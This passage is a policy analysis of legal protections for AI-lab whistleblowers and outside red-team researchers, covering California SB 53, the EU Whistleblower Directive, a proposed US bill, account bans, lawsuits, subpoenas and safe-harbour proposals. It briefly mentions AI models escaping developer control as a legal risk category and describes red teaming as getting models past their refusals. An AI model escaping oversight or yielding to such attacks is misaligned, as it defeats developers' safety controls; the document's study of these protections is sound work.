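California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids them to retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or to make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents such a report. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one would therefore be illegal to the extent that it stopped a covered employee from making a protected report.

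Under SB 53, a covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which describes a safety team and leaves out most of the company. Covered employees may report a violation of the law's safety rules or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

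That second category is wider than it looks, because large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially misleading statements about their compliance. A company that skips a test it promised in its framework, even a minor one, has broken the law. Any employee can report that, including an accountant, because an older California statute (section 1102.5 of the Labor Code) protects all employees who report violations, and SB 53 leaves it intact. But the accountant has no clear protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, even one that could kill thousands.

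Covered employees may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The Office of Emergency Services, the state agency to which developers must report safety incidents, is not on this list. A covered employee who reports a danger to that office by mistake might have no protection if the danger breaks no law.

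Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer accused in a report does not receive that report. Anonymity protects employees less when only a few people in the company knew the reported fact.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is harsher, and reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The word "illusion" seems about right for most staff at a large developer, but it goes too far for a biosecurity researcher there, who has real rights under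 the law.

### The EU Directive and the AI Act

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers far more people. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, volunteers, shareholders, managers, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues who help a whistleblower and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the Directive to reports of breaches of that act.

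The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of law, so in principle it leaves out reports of dangerous but lawful conduct. In practice the AI Act closes much of this gap, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. An employee who sees a grave danger that the company has ignored can often report it as a breach of those duties. The Directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, and breaches that have not happened yet but very likely will.

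Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel. Staff may use it or go straight to a public authority, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for AI in particular. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, note that whoever receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and respond on the substance within three months. They argue that deadlines matter because the belief that nothing will happen is the main thing that keeps people quiet. (In the model from the first section, that is a low *p*.)

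Unlike SB 53 and the US bill, the Directive protects some public disclosures. An employee may go to the press if official reports have not led to suitable action in time, or if the employee has reason to believe the public faces imminent danger.

The Directive's weakness for AI is its geographical reach, because people enforce it through member states' own laws and courts. An engineer in a Paris or Dublin office can use it, but one in San Francisco, where much of the work on frontier models happens, would probably struggle to, even if the model in question was on sale across Europe.

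### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced, would create a federal law specifically for AI staff. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, regardless of how many deaths the danger could cause.

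Under the bill, employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, or colleagues with power to act. A whistleblower who won their case would get their job back, twice the back pay owed with interest, damages, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. The bill would not require companies to set up an internal reporting channel.

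Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want the words "failure to appropriately respond" removed. They argue that an employee would have to prove both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, since the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that the failure occurred, even if they can't prove it. Read literally, though, the wording might leave the earliest warning unprotected, because the first person to notice a danger can't say that the company failed to respond to something nobody had told it about.

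The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action in mid-2026. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had passed neither version when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

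| | California SB 53 | EU Directive with the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Proposed |
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Nearly anyone who learns of a breach through work | Employees and independent contractors, current and former |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, poor responses to serious danger |
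| To whom | State Attorney General, federal authorities, people inside with power to act | Company channel, public authorities, sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people inside with power to act |
| Burden of proof | Employee shows the report contributed, then employer must justify | Employer must justify once employee shows a report and harm | Same as SB 53 |
| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees, remedies under other laws | Interim relief and full compensation, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
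| Internal channel | Anonymous, at large developers | At companies with 50 or more workers | No duty |

Federal law could also take protection away. In June 2026, two House members from opposite parties released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft has its own whistleblower provisions and would make outside audits compulsory, according to *US Federal*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues. But it would also override state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A Senate draft would override them too, according to Stan's September article, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so California staff could gain or lose protection under either draft, depending on which provisions Congress keeps.

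### How the burden of proof shifts

SB 53 and the Senate bill use a two-step test to determine why an employer fired someone, because the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

Suppose a developer fires a researcher five weeks after she reported a dangerous model to the state Attorney General. The company says she broke its data policy. First, she must show that her report was more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence") a contributing factor in the dismissal. It doesn't need to have been the main reason. The timing helps her, and so would an email in which her manager complained about the Attorney General's questions. She doesn't need to prove that anyone bore her ill will. The US Supreme Court confirmed this in 2024 in *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a case under Sarbanes-Oxley, which has the same rule as the Senate bill.

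If she succeeds, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This higher standard has no official number, but people often put it at around 75 percent certainty. The company might produce records showing that it fired five other employees who broke the same policy in the same way. If it had only warned those five, it would probably lose.

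The second step decides close cases. Suppose a judge thinks that the report played some part in the firing, but that there is a 60 percent chance the company would have fired the researcher anyway. If the researcher had to prove that she would have kept her job had she not made the report, she would lose. Under the two-step rule she wins, because a 60 percent chance does not meet the "clear and convincing" standard. Some employers with an honest reason will also lose under this rule. They can reduce that risk by keeping good records and treating staff consistently, while an employee can do little about evidence held in the company's files.

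The first step is even easier under the EU rule, because the employee only has to show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the two are connected, and the employer must prove otherwise. Gitau and colleagues want the Senate bill to include a similar presumption for any action against an employee within 90 days of a report. California already has a 90-day presumption for some other retaliation claims.

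None of this helps someone whose report the law doesn't protect. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the allegation. This looks like the kind of dispute the two-step rule was designed for, but under SB 53 her case would probably never reach the first step, because harm to children from an ordinary consumer product, however serious, is not one of the law's three routes to catastrophe. She would need to show that she had reported a violation of some law.

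### A regulator, an evaluator and a contractor

California's SB 53 protects a biologist on a developer's risk team who discovers that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen and tells the state's Attorney General. Her job, the danger and the recipient of her report all qualify. If the company retaliates, she can immediately ask a court for a temporary order by showing reasonable cause, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. The Senate bill would also protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond properly. In Europe, she would have to connect the danger to a breach of the AI Act, which should not be hard.

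A software engineer who doesn't handle safety risks has much less protection than a colleague who does, even if they make the same report. SB 53 protects the engineer's report only if it describes a violation of law. The Senate bill would treat both employees alike.

An engineer assigned to help a visiting evaluator might mention that the company left several failed runs out of the data it handed over. SB 53 would cover that remark if it were made to a federal agency and concerned a protected subject. But none of the three laws lists private evaluators as recipients, so speaking to METR or Apollo Research is treated like speaking to any other outsider. Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI over contacts of this kind, which OpenAI disputes.

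Ganz and Koch also point out that employers may argue that an employee who raises concerns as part of the job is not a whistleblower. California's older statute expressly rules out that argument, so the difficulty there is who receives the report. If the engineer repeats the concern to a manager, that report is protected, but the original one is still unprotected. At the second step, the company could say that it fired the engineer for sharing data with an outsider, and would have done so even if the engineer had never spoken to the manager. That could well be a legitimate reason in law, so being more open may weaken the engineer's case.

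Developers could fix this fairly easily without new legislation. The Directive lets companies appoint an outside party to run their internal reporting channel. A developer in Europe could therefore authorise its evaluator to receive reports, which would give staff's conversations with the evaluator a good claim to protection. American developers could promise similar protection by contract, though staff would have to enforce it under contract law.

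In the third case, a researcher at an evaluation organisation notices that a developer published the favourable results and dropped the others, and wants to tell a regulator. SB 53 refers to "an employee" without specifying whose, but the rest of the section suggests the developer's own, and a court would probably read it that way. The Senate bill defines an employer as someone who pays the person for their work, which here is the evaluation organisation. The bill would stop the organisation from firing the researcher, but it wouldn't stop the developer from ending the evaluation and never inviting the organisation back. A freelance evaluator whom the developer pays directly would have more protection than a member of METR's staff.

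Gitau and colleagues compare this with *Lawson v. FMR*, a 2014 case in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects the employees of a public company's contractors. The comparison is only partly apt, because the whistleblowers in *Lawson* sued the contractor that employed them, while evaluators mostly need protection from the client. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose fits evaluators better. It would cover anyone to whom a developer grants access to a non-public system under a written agreement, and would bar retaliation by any party that can influence their work under a contract, paid or unpaid.

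European law already protects people who work for contractors, as well as the contractors themselves, and it lists the early cancellation of a service contract as a form of retaliation. It is less certain whether letting a contract run out and picking someone else would also count as retaliation by a developer.

The confidentiality agreement is a problem for the American researcher too. OpenAI's 2025 terms make an exception for disclosures that a law or court requires, but whistleblower laws permit disclosures and almost never require them, so an evaluator who volunteers information to a regulator can't rely on that exception.

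### Equity and visas

Some employees are legally protected but would be unwise to rely on that protection. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The Senate bill would double back pay, but the courts have not settled whether back pay includes unvested shares. If it doesn't, employees would receive twice the cash portion, or 86 to 112 percent of their total pay, which would roughly replace what they had lost without adding a penalty for the employer. They would also get nothing for any rise in the value of the shares, and at a fast-growing company that rise can be worth more than the salary.

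Foreign employees have less time to wait for a remedy. A worker on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Under the Senate bill, a whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to court only if the department had reached no final decision after 180 days. The temporary permission to stay that Ganz and Koch propose would help. SB 53's quick court orders might also help, if a judge put the employee back on the payroll within the 60 days.

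Neither SB 53 nor the Senate bill fines companies for retaliation. SB 53's civil penalties, up to $1 million each, are for failures such as not publishing a safety framework. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a developer earning $5 billion a year.

### What happened under earlier whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws for AI staff are too new to have a track record. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year, starting in 2027. For now, evidence on how such laws work comes from other industries, mainly from accounting fraud cases.

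Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17 percent, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, 7 percent. Of the employees whose names were known, 82 percent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure, or had lost significant responsibilities. That figure is based on the accounts of at most a few dozen people, and most of the period came before Sarbanes-Oxley, when whistleblowers had weak protection.

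Campaigners often cite a larger figure. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers bring 40 percent of fraud to light, against 16.5 percent for internal audits. Their figures closely match a 2016 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which counted tips from anyone, including customers and suppliers, and only about half of those tips came from employees. Insiders matter a great deal by either figure, but the lower one is a better guide to what employees do at large companies.

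The whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 disappointed their supporters. In *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly (2007) examined all of the more than 700 decisions the Department of Labor made on Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers in the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 percent of appeals. Some of the claims must have been weak, and settlements don't count as wins, but Moberly also found that officials read the law's protections narrowly and sometimes misapplied them. Grassley and Patrick Leahy, two senators who helped write the law, complained that the department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the public company, a loophole Congress closed in 2010.

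All of those employees had the favourable two-step burden of proof, but it did little for those whose cases failed on whether they counted as whistleblowers. This is a bad sign for SB 53, whose definition of a covered employee invites the same argument. A developer's lawyers will first ask whether the employee was "responsible" for the risk of critical incidents, and a judge may never consider why the employee was dismissed.

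There is better evidence that people speak up more when retaliation costs them less. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used increases in unemployment benefits that US states made at different times. More generous benefits make losing a job less painful but have no obvious effect on how dangerous a workplace is. Where benefits rose, employees filed more safety complaints with the federal workplace regulator. This tests *C*, the cost of punishment, with the advantage that nobody had to win a lawsuit. For AI staff, the equivalent would be a defence fund or savings. Unemployment benefits are tiny next to an AI researcher's pay, so the size of the effect won't carry over, though the direction probably does.

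Rewards may work better than protection. In health care, where a US law lets people sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money recovered, Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The gap may also have other causes, such as how easily a nurse or a clerk can spot a false bill. But a reward gives people a reason to report whether or not they care about the outcome, so it can persuade someone whom protection alone would leave undecided. None of the three laws for AI staff offers a reward. A share of recovered money would be hard to arrange when a report prevents a disaster, because there would be no money to recover.

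Whistleblower complaints also seem to change how companies behave. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, Wilde (2017) found that firms became less likely to misreport their accounts, compared with similar firms, after employees filed complaints against them. The difference lasted at least two years. The complaints may not explain all of it, because new managers or a regulator's visit may arrive around the same time.

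Accounting fraud is easier to report than a dangerous model because there is a rule, a document that breaks it, and usually a sum of money. A safety researcher is often reporting a forecast that colleagues with the same data may honestly reject. An AI whistleblower's belief is therefore easier to attack as unreasonable, and it is more important for an agency to have staff who can judge the report, which Ganz and Koch also recommend.

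### Trade secrets and false reports

AI companies have more to lose from a leak than most employers. A report that a model can design a pathogen might reveal how to get the model to do it, and a report about weak security might help a thief find the weaknesses.

American laws mostly limit the risk of exposing sensitive information by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to the public. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests and directs the Attorney General to weigh trade secrets and security before passing them on. Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, but this immunity doesn't mention dangers that break no law. Officials can also leak or get hacked, and a state agency that collects warnings about frontier models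 is an attractive target. These risks are a good reason to use secure channels and limit who reads the reports, but not to keep the information from the government altogether, because then the company alone would decide which of its dangers the authorities may know about.

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect public disclosure at least where there is an imminent and material danger, which they acknowledge would be unprecedented in the United States. If regulators ignore a true warning, the press may be the only route left. But an employee can misjudge how imminent a danger is, and nobody can take back a method for making a weapon once it is published. The EU's conditions for protecting public disclosure are a reasonable compromise for AI if the law also requires employees to publish no more than is needed to show the danger, which would usually leave out technical detail.

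All three laws protect an employee whose report turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee reasonably believed it. If protection depended on being right, nobody could safely report a risk that was still uncertain, and a report would be little use once the risk was certain. Employees who knowingly lie get no protection, and the Directive requires member states to penalise them.

A 90-day presumption would give employees who expect to be fired for poor work a reason to file a complaint first. The employer can still defend the firing with records from before the complaint, and under SB 53 a temporary court order does not stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct. Some opportunists will get a settlement anyway, but a developer can bear the loss of money and management time far more easily than an honest employee can bear the loss of a job.

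## Lawsuits and account bans against outside researchers, and the safe harbour proposals

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from the companies that employ or pay them. Outside researchers have no such tie to a developer, but most leading models run only on computers their developers control, so researchers must open an account and accept the developer's terms of service to test them.

### Terms of service and account bans

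To find out whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, someone has to ask it and then try to get round its refusal. Researchers call this red teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers prohibited much of this work. The companies wrote these rules to stop misuse, with good reason, since a researcher's prompt can be identical to a criminal's.

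Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. They do describe the case of an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly, without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people opening new accounts. It also warned in its terms that if anyone knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

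Losing access might deter most researchers even though a few hundred dollars would not, because they often need the same account for all their other work. Longpre et al. heard in informal discussions with colleagues that many researchers waited for someone else to go first and then stayed within the limits that person had tested. Some chose milder material, such as text instead of offensive images. These reports come only from people who did the research anyway, so they probably understate the problem.

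According to the same paper, OpenAI often took no action against such testing. That is better for researchers than strict enforcement, but when most serious testers are breaking the terms, a company can punish whichever of them it chooses and cite a real violation.

A researcher who loses an account is unlikely to get it back in court. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that a US appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim over its cancelled Facebook account. The court held that Meta had acted as a publisher and was therefore immune under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That immunity may not cover an AI developer that shuts out a tester, but the developer may not need it if its terms let it close any account without giving a reason.

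### How a suit that fails can still silence

A developer can stop a researcher's testing by closing their account, and a lawsuit can also punish them for publishing. An American developer could sue for breach of its terms. It could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil suits over unauthorised access to a computer, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Courts have not settled how far either law applies to tricking a chatbot. In 2024 OpenAI argued that the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had in effect hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence. A developer could also sue for defamation, though a well-known American company would generally have to prove that the critic knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the chance that it was.

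These claims are often weak, but defending against a weak claim still costs money. In the first section's model, *C* for an outside critic includes the whole cost of the defence. Suppose a researcher is certain to win any lawsuit over a report, but winning would cost $200,000. If the researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance of being sued, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000. A large company can easily afford to spend as much on its own lawyers.

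Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026) argues that something similar happened in Louisiana, where a federal suit silenced disinformation researchers before it was dismissed. Techdirt is openly hostile to the plaintiffs, but defendants do have to pay their lawyers long before a judge rules.

### X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies hate speech and misinformation online. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, CCDH published reports that the platform was allowing both to spread. Musk renamed the platform X in late July 2023, and about a week later the company sued CCDH. The company said CCDH had breached X's terms by collecting posts automatically and had used another organisation's login to get more data. X also accused CCDH of making misleading claims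 to drive advertisers away, and said it had lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising as a result.

The claims included breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to Nayar, who co-wrote an account of the case for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. X sued over how CCDH had gathered the data and tried to recover the money it lost when advertisers reacted to the reports. It did not sue for defamation, which would have put the truth of the reports at issue. If courts accepted this approach, a company could collect damages for an accurate report whenever the researcher had broken its terms while doing the research, as most people who red-team AI models do.

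The district court dismissed X's case against CCDH on 25 March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). The judge wrote that the case was about punishing the defendants for their speech. X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, online by 1 October 2026, reports that the appeal judges also seemed sceptical. One questioned X's claim for contract damages, and another doubted that CCDH and a second nonprofit could be liable for publishing true information. CCDH was still defending itself more than two years after winning in the only court to have ruled.

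The suit may have affected many people whom X never sued. Longpre and colleagues cite a November 2023 *Ars Technica* report that more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit from Musk. People can be wrong about their own motives, and X had ended free access to its data earlier that year, which would have stopped some projects anyway. But even if fear was the deciding reason for only a third of them, it stopped more than 30 researchers.

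In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. Ahmed is British and was living in the United States as a permanent resident. A federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. Neither a platform's promise nor a legal defence fund can protect a foreign researcher from losing the right to enter or stay in a country.

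### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A company can also put legal pressure on critics without suing them. A party to a lawsuit can send people outside the case a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Musk had sued OpenAI to stop its conversion into a for-profit company, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was the Future of Life Institute, which grades OpenAI in its safety index.

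*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes how OpenAI subpoenaed The Midas Project, a watchdog whose only employee is its founder, Tyler Johnston. The group had helped produce *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company. On 19 August a man brought the legal papers to Johnston's home. OpenAI demanded the names of the group's funders, the dates and amounts of their donations, and every document the group had about OpenAI's governance and restructuring. The group's sources included former OpenAI employees who had spoken in confidence, so full compliance would have identified them to OpenAI. Former employees who talk to a watchdog therefore also have to consider how well it could resist a subpoena.

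Encode, a three-person policy group that had worked on California's SB 53, received a similar demand. A sheriff's deputy served another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. Mowshowitz reprints the nine requests in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned links to Musk, in some cases together with Meta or the Future of Life Institute, and another concerned bids to buy OpenAI. In the other three, which were much broader, OpenAI asked for a list of all Encode's funders, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents about "SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". The legislature was still debating the bill at the time.

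OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, publicly explained the company's reasons. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. According to The Decoder, he also said the subpoenas were not a separate lawsuit against Encode or Calvin. Kwon added that lawyers normally begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate, that deputies often work part-time delivering legal papers, and that the delivery firm had called Calvin beforehand. He said OpenAI had suggested changes to SB 53 but had not opposed it. He also said The Midas Project had campaigned against the restructuring soon after the group was formed, which raised the same questions about funding.

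Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk, since a party to a lawsuit can fairly ask whether its opponent is paying a group that files a brief in the case. It doesn't fit the questions about SB 53 well, because Encode's conversations with legislators had no obvious bearing on Musk's claims. A lawyer's carelessness might explain those questions, but OpenAI reportedly asked another nonprofit for its documents on two other California bills. A broad request can be narrowed, but the recipient needs a lawyer to do it. According to Field, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's plans said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. The requests went well beyond OpenAI's stated purpose, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone.

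Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year, so a $30,000 legal bill would have consumed at least 40 percent of its income. Johnston learned that he did not have to hand over everything. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. An uninsured critic faces a higher *C* the next time, even if the first demand came to nothing.

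Calvin and Johnston both described the demands in public. Calvin says that he objected to handing over private messages and that OpenAI never replied. By October 2025, Kwon was saying that the period for gathering evidence had closed. Musk lost the underlying case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly criticised the subpoenas and wrote that doing so was "possibly a risk to my whole career". Kwon maintained that staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation.

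### Laws against abusive suits

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit that aims to punish speech. Many US states have laws against such suits. Under California's, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The company suing must then show, with evidence, that its claim has at least some merit. If it can't, the judge strikes the claim and the company pays the defendant's legal fees. In California's state courts, the defendant's motion to strike also generally halts discovery, the exchange of documents and testimony that makes lawsuits so expensive.

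Laws like California's do more to keep critics solvent than to deter rich companies from suing. Suppose that defending a case to the end costs $500,000 and a motion to strike costs $60,000. A critic who is certain to win could spend $500,000 without such a law, but with one spends $60,000 and later recovers most or all of it from the company. If the company also spends $60,000 on its own lawyers, the failed suit costs it about $120,000, which matters little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

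CCDH used the California law against X's state-law claims. The law does not cover claims under federal statutes, so the judge had to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act claim separately. Congress has not passed an equivalent, and state laws vary in strength, so companies have a reason to choose carefully where they sue.

These laws are also little help against a subpoena, because a subpoena is not a claim against the person who receives it. Under the federal rules, a recipient can object in writing, and the sender must then ask a judge to enforce the demand. Objecting costs little if the sender then gives up, as OpenAI seems to have done with Calvin. A judge can also make the sender pay for imposing an undue burden, but the recipient usually has to litigate to get the money. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that fighting OpenAI's subpoenas could cost as much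 as answering them, and that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

The EU adopted its own directive on abusive suits in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers civil cases with a cross-border element. Courts can dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make the claimant put up money in advance for the defendant's costs, and impose penalties. They must also refuse to enforce a judgment from outside the EU if the suit was abusive, so a researcher in Berlin would have some protection against a developer that sued in Texas.

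### The 2024 safe harbour proposal

Laws against abusive lawsuits help researchers only after they have been sued, and they can't restore a banned account. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary promises in advance, one not to sue researchers and one not to ban their accounts. The promises would cover research into any flaw in a released system, including research that the company's usage rules would otherwise forbid.

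Under the first promise, the legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue or threaten to sue anyone doing good-faith research within its published rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

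Under the second promise, the technical safe harbour, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would not restrict research because the findings might hurt the company. It would also run an access programme with independent review of applications, let suspended users appeal through an open process, and reinstate anyone it had suspended wrongly.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the rules cover, report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting services or harming users. Anyone who came across other people's private data would have to stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

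The most important condition in Longpre and colleagues' proposal would take away the developer's power to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research, but both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a company could withdraw protection from the researcher whose findings hurt it most. Under the proposal, if there were a lawsuit, a court would decide after the fact whether the researcher had followed the rules.

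Researchers need faster protection against account bans, because software can suspend them in the middle of a test. The proposal offers two options. Universities, nonprofits or a public body could approve researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant. Meta had already given the University of Michigan a similar role in research on its social media data. Alternatively, the developer could keep control of access but publish its criteria, answer applicants by a deadline and let independent reviewers hear appeals. The first option gives the developer less control, but Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the developer could still choose friendly partners and leave out critical ones.

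When Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three companies, OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems, such as breaking into someone's account, and not a model that produced hate speech or instructions for a crime. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper, but the exact scope remained unclear.

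### Whether a safe harbour shelters misuse

Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would give no new protection to criminals who claim to be researchers, because the protection depends on conduct. Someone who extracts a dangerous recipe and then sells it has broken the rules, so the developer can still sue and the police can still investigate.

This reply is convincing for the legal promise. A criminal who plans to misuse a model is unlikely to worry much about a civil suit from its developer, and a court can examine what the person did with the results. The reply is less convincing for the technical promise, because review after the fact comes too late if the model has already given someone a method for making a pathogen. The developer needs to be able to interrupt such a conversation.

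Appeals also attract people who falsely claim to be researchers. Suppose a developer suspends 10,000 accounts in a month for dangerous requests, and 100 of them belong to honest researchers. All 100 appeal, and so do 495 of the others (5 percent). If reviewers accept 90 percent of the honest appeals and 5 percent of the false ones, they reinstate 90 researchers and about 25 impostors. Most developers would find that hard to accept when the requests concern biological weapons, though perhaps not when they concern copyright or political bias.

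Advance registration would improve these numbers. A researcher who filed a test plan with a university before the suspension is much easier to believe than someone who first mentions research afterwards. A developer can also keep its filters running while it protects the account, so a registered researcher might see a blocked answer but would not lose access for asking. For the most dangerous subjects, the developer could require prior approval and secure facilities. These concerns don't justify banning people who show that an image generator copies films, because a false appeal in such a case does far less damage.

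Registration has a drawback for researchers too, because they have to tell someone what they are investigating. A critic who doesn't trust the developer would want the university to keep the plan confidential unless a dispute arose.

### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers and developers implement safe harbours. Their version covers auditing as well as safety research. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and the protection must not create a liability gap, where nobody is responsible for the harm a careless auditor causes. For example, an auditor who left a copy of a model's weights on an unprotected laptop should not escape liability by claiming good intentions.

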